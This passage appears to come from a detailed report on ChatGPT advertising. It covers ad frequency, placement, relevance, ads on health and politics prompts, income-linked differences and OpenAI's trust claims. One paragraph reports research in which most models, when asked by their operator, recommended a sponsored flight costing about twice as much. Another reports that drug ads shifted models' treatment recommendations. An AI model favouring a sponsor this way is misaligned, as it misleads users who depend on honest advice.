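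Timing matters too, though less than the growth in advertisers might suggest. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* explained to marketers who couldn't find their ads that only some eligible accounts could get them at launch. The number of advertisers grew quickly after that. SE Ranking counted 1,159 in July, and Writesonic saw 4,228 brands on a single day in November. Yet Writesonic's average ad frequency for the 30 days to November 30 was 13.6%, close to Evertune's rate in the spring. The two companies use different prompts, so this is only weak evidence that OpenAI held the frequency steady.

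Adblock Plus (2026), which makes an ad blocker, counted about 25 million blocked ChatGPT ads between April 30 and August 17, an average of 1.6 million a week. The weekly count rose to almost 2.8 million in the last week of that period. The increase could come from more ads per user, more users with ads or more people running the blocker.

The same prompt can also show an ad on one try and not on the next. The advertising software company Adthena ran more than 1,500 prompts early in the test, and some ads appeared only on the third or fourth try, according to Adegbola in *ChatGPT ads expand as more brands and trigger patterns emerge*. If a prompt has a 26% chance of showing an ad on each try, and the tries are independent, it has about a 70% chance of showing at least one ad in four tries. Seeing no ad after asking a question once is therefore weak evidence that the question can't trigger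 one.

### Position, label and number

SE Ranking's results are consistent with the launch rules on the position and number of ads. All 12,974 ads it recorded appeared below the answer, and each was a single offer with no competing ad beside it. Given that there were no exceptions, the true rate of ads shown beside a competing ad under the same conditions was probably below 1 in 4,300.

Adthena had seen exceptions earlier in the year. It reports in *ChatGPT ads trial* that Best Buy got two sponsored spots in one response to a question about iPhones. In April it found two separate New Balance ads in a single answer, which it called being "Double Parked" in *Inside ChatGPT ads* (2026), an article it sponsored on Search Engine Land.

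These are the clearest reported departures from the limit of one ad unit at a time. Adthena was tracking more than 50,000 ad placements a day by then but didn't report how many were doubles, so they may have been a brief experiment or a fault. Adthena also sells a tool that shows advertisers who appears beside them, so it benefits from publicizing unusual sightings. Still, the two cases look independent and involve named brands, which makes them hard to dismiss. SE Ranking's clean result in July doesn't contradict them, because OpenAI could have fixed the problem in between.

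Adthena and the academic auditors agree that ads were separate from ChatGPT's answers. Adthena saw a clear "Sponsored" label on the early ads, and the auditors described ads as "clearly separated from the LLM's response text". Adthena, the auditors and SE Ranking all looked at the product before October, when OpenAI added visual ads during image generation. Deda wrote in August that OpenAI was already testing placements with several advertisers, which would make the one-ad limit much harder to defend.

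### How well ads matched the conversation

To measure relevance, SE Ranking turned each prompt, ad and answer into an embedding and calculated how similar they were in meaning. It then paired ads with random prompts from the same dataset. SE Ranking counted an ad as off-topic if it was no closer to its real prompt than ads typically were to random prompts.

By this test, 14.35% of the ads had essentially nothing to do with the prompt. The test is lenient. When staff checked a sample by hand, they found more ads that passed but didn't suit what the user wanted, so Deda thinks the true share is somewhat higher.

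The share of ads that were off-topic varied widely by subject. It was 2.6% for pet prompts and 4% for travel prompts, but 51.1% for relationships and 54.2% for news and politics. A prompt about the best dating apps drew an ad for Quince, which sells clothing and jewelry. A prompt about subscribing to the *Star-Ledger* newspaper drew one for a Texas electricity company.

Deda suggests that the system interprets advertisers' context hints too broadly, or that it runs out of closely matching conversations. OpenAI's bans may be part of the explanation. Dating services and political campaigns can't advertise in ChatGPT, so the most relevant ads for those prompts are missing and other ads fill the space, though OpenAI could leave it empty.

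Personalization could also inflate the count. SE Ranking compared each ad with the current prompt and answer, so an ad that OpenAI picked because of an earlier chat would look like a mistake. Deda doesn't report whether the test accounts had personalization on.

Seer Interactive scored ads from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the response above them. Over about two weeks in July, the share of ads with no meaningful connection fell from 22% to 4%, which Seer calls an improvement. But the share it rated on topic also fell, from 50% to 38%, and the average score fell from 3.39 to 3.29.

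WIRED had a better experience, with every ad it saw relating to the question. A request for help with a trip to Palm Springs, for example, brought up a Booking.com ad for searching hotels there. Questions that named a brand, such as Netflix or DoorDash, sometimes drew an ad for a direct competitor. This practice is old in search advertising, and no launch rule forbids it, but it can put an ad for one company directly under ChatGPT's recommendation of another.

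### Ads on health and politics prompts

SE Ranking found ads in ChatGPT on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts, or roughly 720 out of 2,500. When it had earlier run the same prompts in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, the healthcare rate was 2.64%.

This would look like hundreds of breaches in one day under the February rule, which excluded "health" without qualification, but by July 23 OpenAI ruled out only personal and mental health conversations.

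A prompt about healthcare doesn't always reveal something about the user's health. For example, someone who asks for the "best dental insurance with no waiting period" has disclosed no illness. "My biopsy came back positive, what should I ask the surgeon?" is personal, and ChatGPT should show no ad under it. SE Ranking chose its prompts for their commercial purpose, so its sample probably contains many like the insurance question and few like the biopsy question.

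The figure therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI broke the July rules. Some of those 720 ads could have appeared under personal questions, but SE Ranking didn't separate those questions from its other prompts.

The comparison with Google mostly reflects Google's own ad practices. Deda points out that the company has had more than two decades to develop restrictions on sensitive subjects. However, Google's AI Mode showed ads on 44.7% of finance prompts, compared with 15.21% in ChatGPT.

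ChatGPT showed ads on 28.76% of news and politics prompts, and AI Mode on 6.8%. These figures call for even more caution because many of the prompts were about newspaper or newsletter subscriptions, which are hardly political conversations.

A better test would use pairs of prompts on the same subject, one general and one personal, and repeat each several times because the same prompt doesn't always show an ad. If a quarter of the general prompts showed ads and none of 300 personal ones did, the true rate for personal prompts would probably be below 1%. Nobody seems to have published such a test of ChatGPT. In March, The Capitol Forum tried sensitive prompts on a different chatbot, DeepAI, and got ads that a children's advocate called "so exactly on topic".

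### Who was shown more ads

The academic auditors, unlike the marketing companies, examined whether ads reach some people more than others. They based their accounts on the income and racial makeup of different neighborhoods. Accounts associated with lower incomes got more ads, regardless of race. Race had no statistically significant effect, though the auditors caution that their sample was too small to settle the question.

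The odds of an ad fell by about 2% (a factor of 0.98) for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If this effect compounds evenly across the range, an account associated with $100,000 has about 36% (0.98^50) of the odds of one associated with $50,000. This is only a rough estimate because it is sensitive to rounding (a factor of 0.985 would give 47%).

Communicate Online reports that the researchers can't explain the pattern and don't allege deliberate targeting. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the system may have valued some audiences differently. No ad rule forbids either. Three of the researchers have since written for a policy audience about who sees the ads, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026). The pattern complicates OpenAI's argument that ads widen access, if the people with the least money also see the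 most ads.

### Whether advertisers appear in the answers

Two of the marketing companies checked whether the advertiser also appeared in the answer above its ad. SE Ranking found the advertiser's website among the cited sources in 3.63% of cases and its name in 4.44% of answers. Seer's figures were similar, at 3.3% for citations and 5.4% for names.

These figures are evidence against the simplest suspicion, that buying an ad also buys a place in ChatGPT's advice. They can't rule out a smaller effect, because neither company measured how often the same brands appeared before they advertised. For example, a brand's appearances could have doubled from 2% of answers to 4% and still be consistent with the results.

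*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that a clearly labeled drug ad raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6% in a test of 12 AI models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. ChatGPT should normally avoid this problem because its model doesn't see the ads. But if a user shares an ad through "Ask ChatGPT", the study suggests that a label won't stop it from influencing the model.

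Models also tend to comply when their operator asks them to favor a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when gently instructed to. The newer study looked for ways users could avoid this. The most effective was a short request for a table, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. These findings are not evidence that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions.

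### OpenAI's own results

On March 26, about six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates, and said the ads were continuing to become more relevant. It called these results encouraging and cited them in support of expanding to Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

OpenAI gave no figures and didn't say what the trust metrics were, how many people they covered or how large a fall it could have detected. In the first weeks, it could have measured the effect of ads well by comparing eligible users who got them with those who didn't, but it published no such comparison. Trust may also take longer than six weeks to decline.

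Low dismissal rates are limited evidence that users don't mind the ads. Users have to open a menu to hide an ad, and the next answer can bring another. In SE Ranking's own campaigns, 97,000 views led to 1,263 clicks, or 1.3%, which suggests that people rarely interact with the ads at all. If almost everyone scrolls past, few people will dismiss an ad whether or not they mind it.

### Reported breaches

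The best-documented complaints about ads on excluded plans predate the test. In early December 2025, according to NDTV, a Plus subscriber asking about Windows BitLocker posted a screenshot of what he called ads to shop at Target, and another user reported an ad on a Pro account. Storyboard18's *OpenAI addresses user complaints over "promotional messages" in ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that there were "no live tests for ads" and that the screenshots were "either not real or not ads".

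Those messages appeared before OpenAI had written its ad rules, so they didn't break them. They show that OpenAI defines an ad more narrowly than many users do. A Plus subscriber who sees a shopping suggestion today may therefore think the company has broken its promise, even though it hasn't by its own definition. In March, the marketer Glenn Gabe checked Plus accounts and saw no ads.

The best-supported case since February of practice contradicting a published rule came in April, when ads appeared for logged-out users while OpenAI's site still ruled them out. The next best supported is the double ads Adthena reported. Seer's July data may show a third, since 5.1% of the ads it saw fell under "legal services & legal tech" several weeks before OpenAI allowed law firms to advertise. But that category includes software companies, which were already allowed. By late November, when the rules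 permitted law firms, the injury law firm Morgan & Morgan was among the ten advertisers Writesonic saw most often.

No comparable evidence exists for ads shown to minors. The marketing companies don't report using any accounts registered to teenagers, and nobody has counted the ads shown to minors whom OpenAI mistakes for adults. Counting them would require the cooperation of real teenagers and their parents, or access to OpenAI's records.
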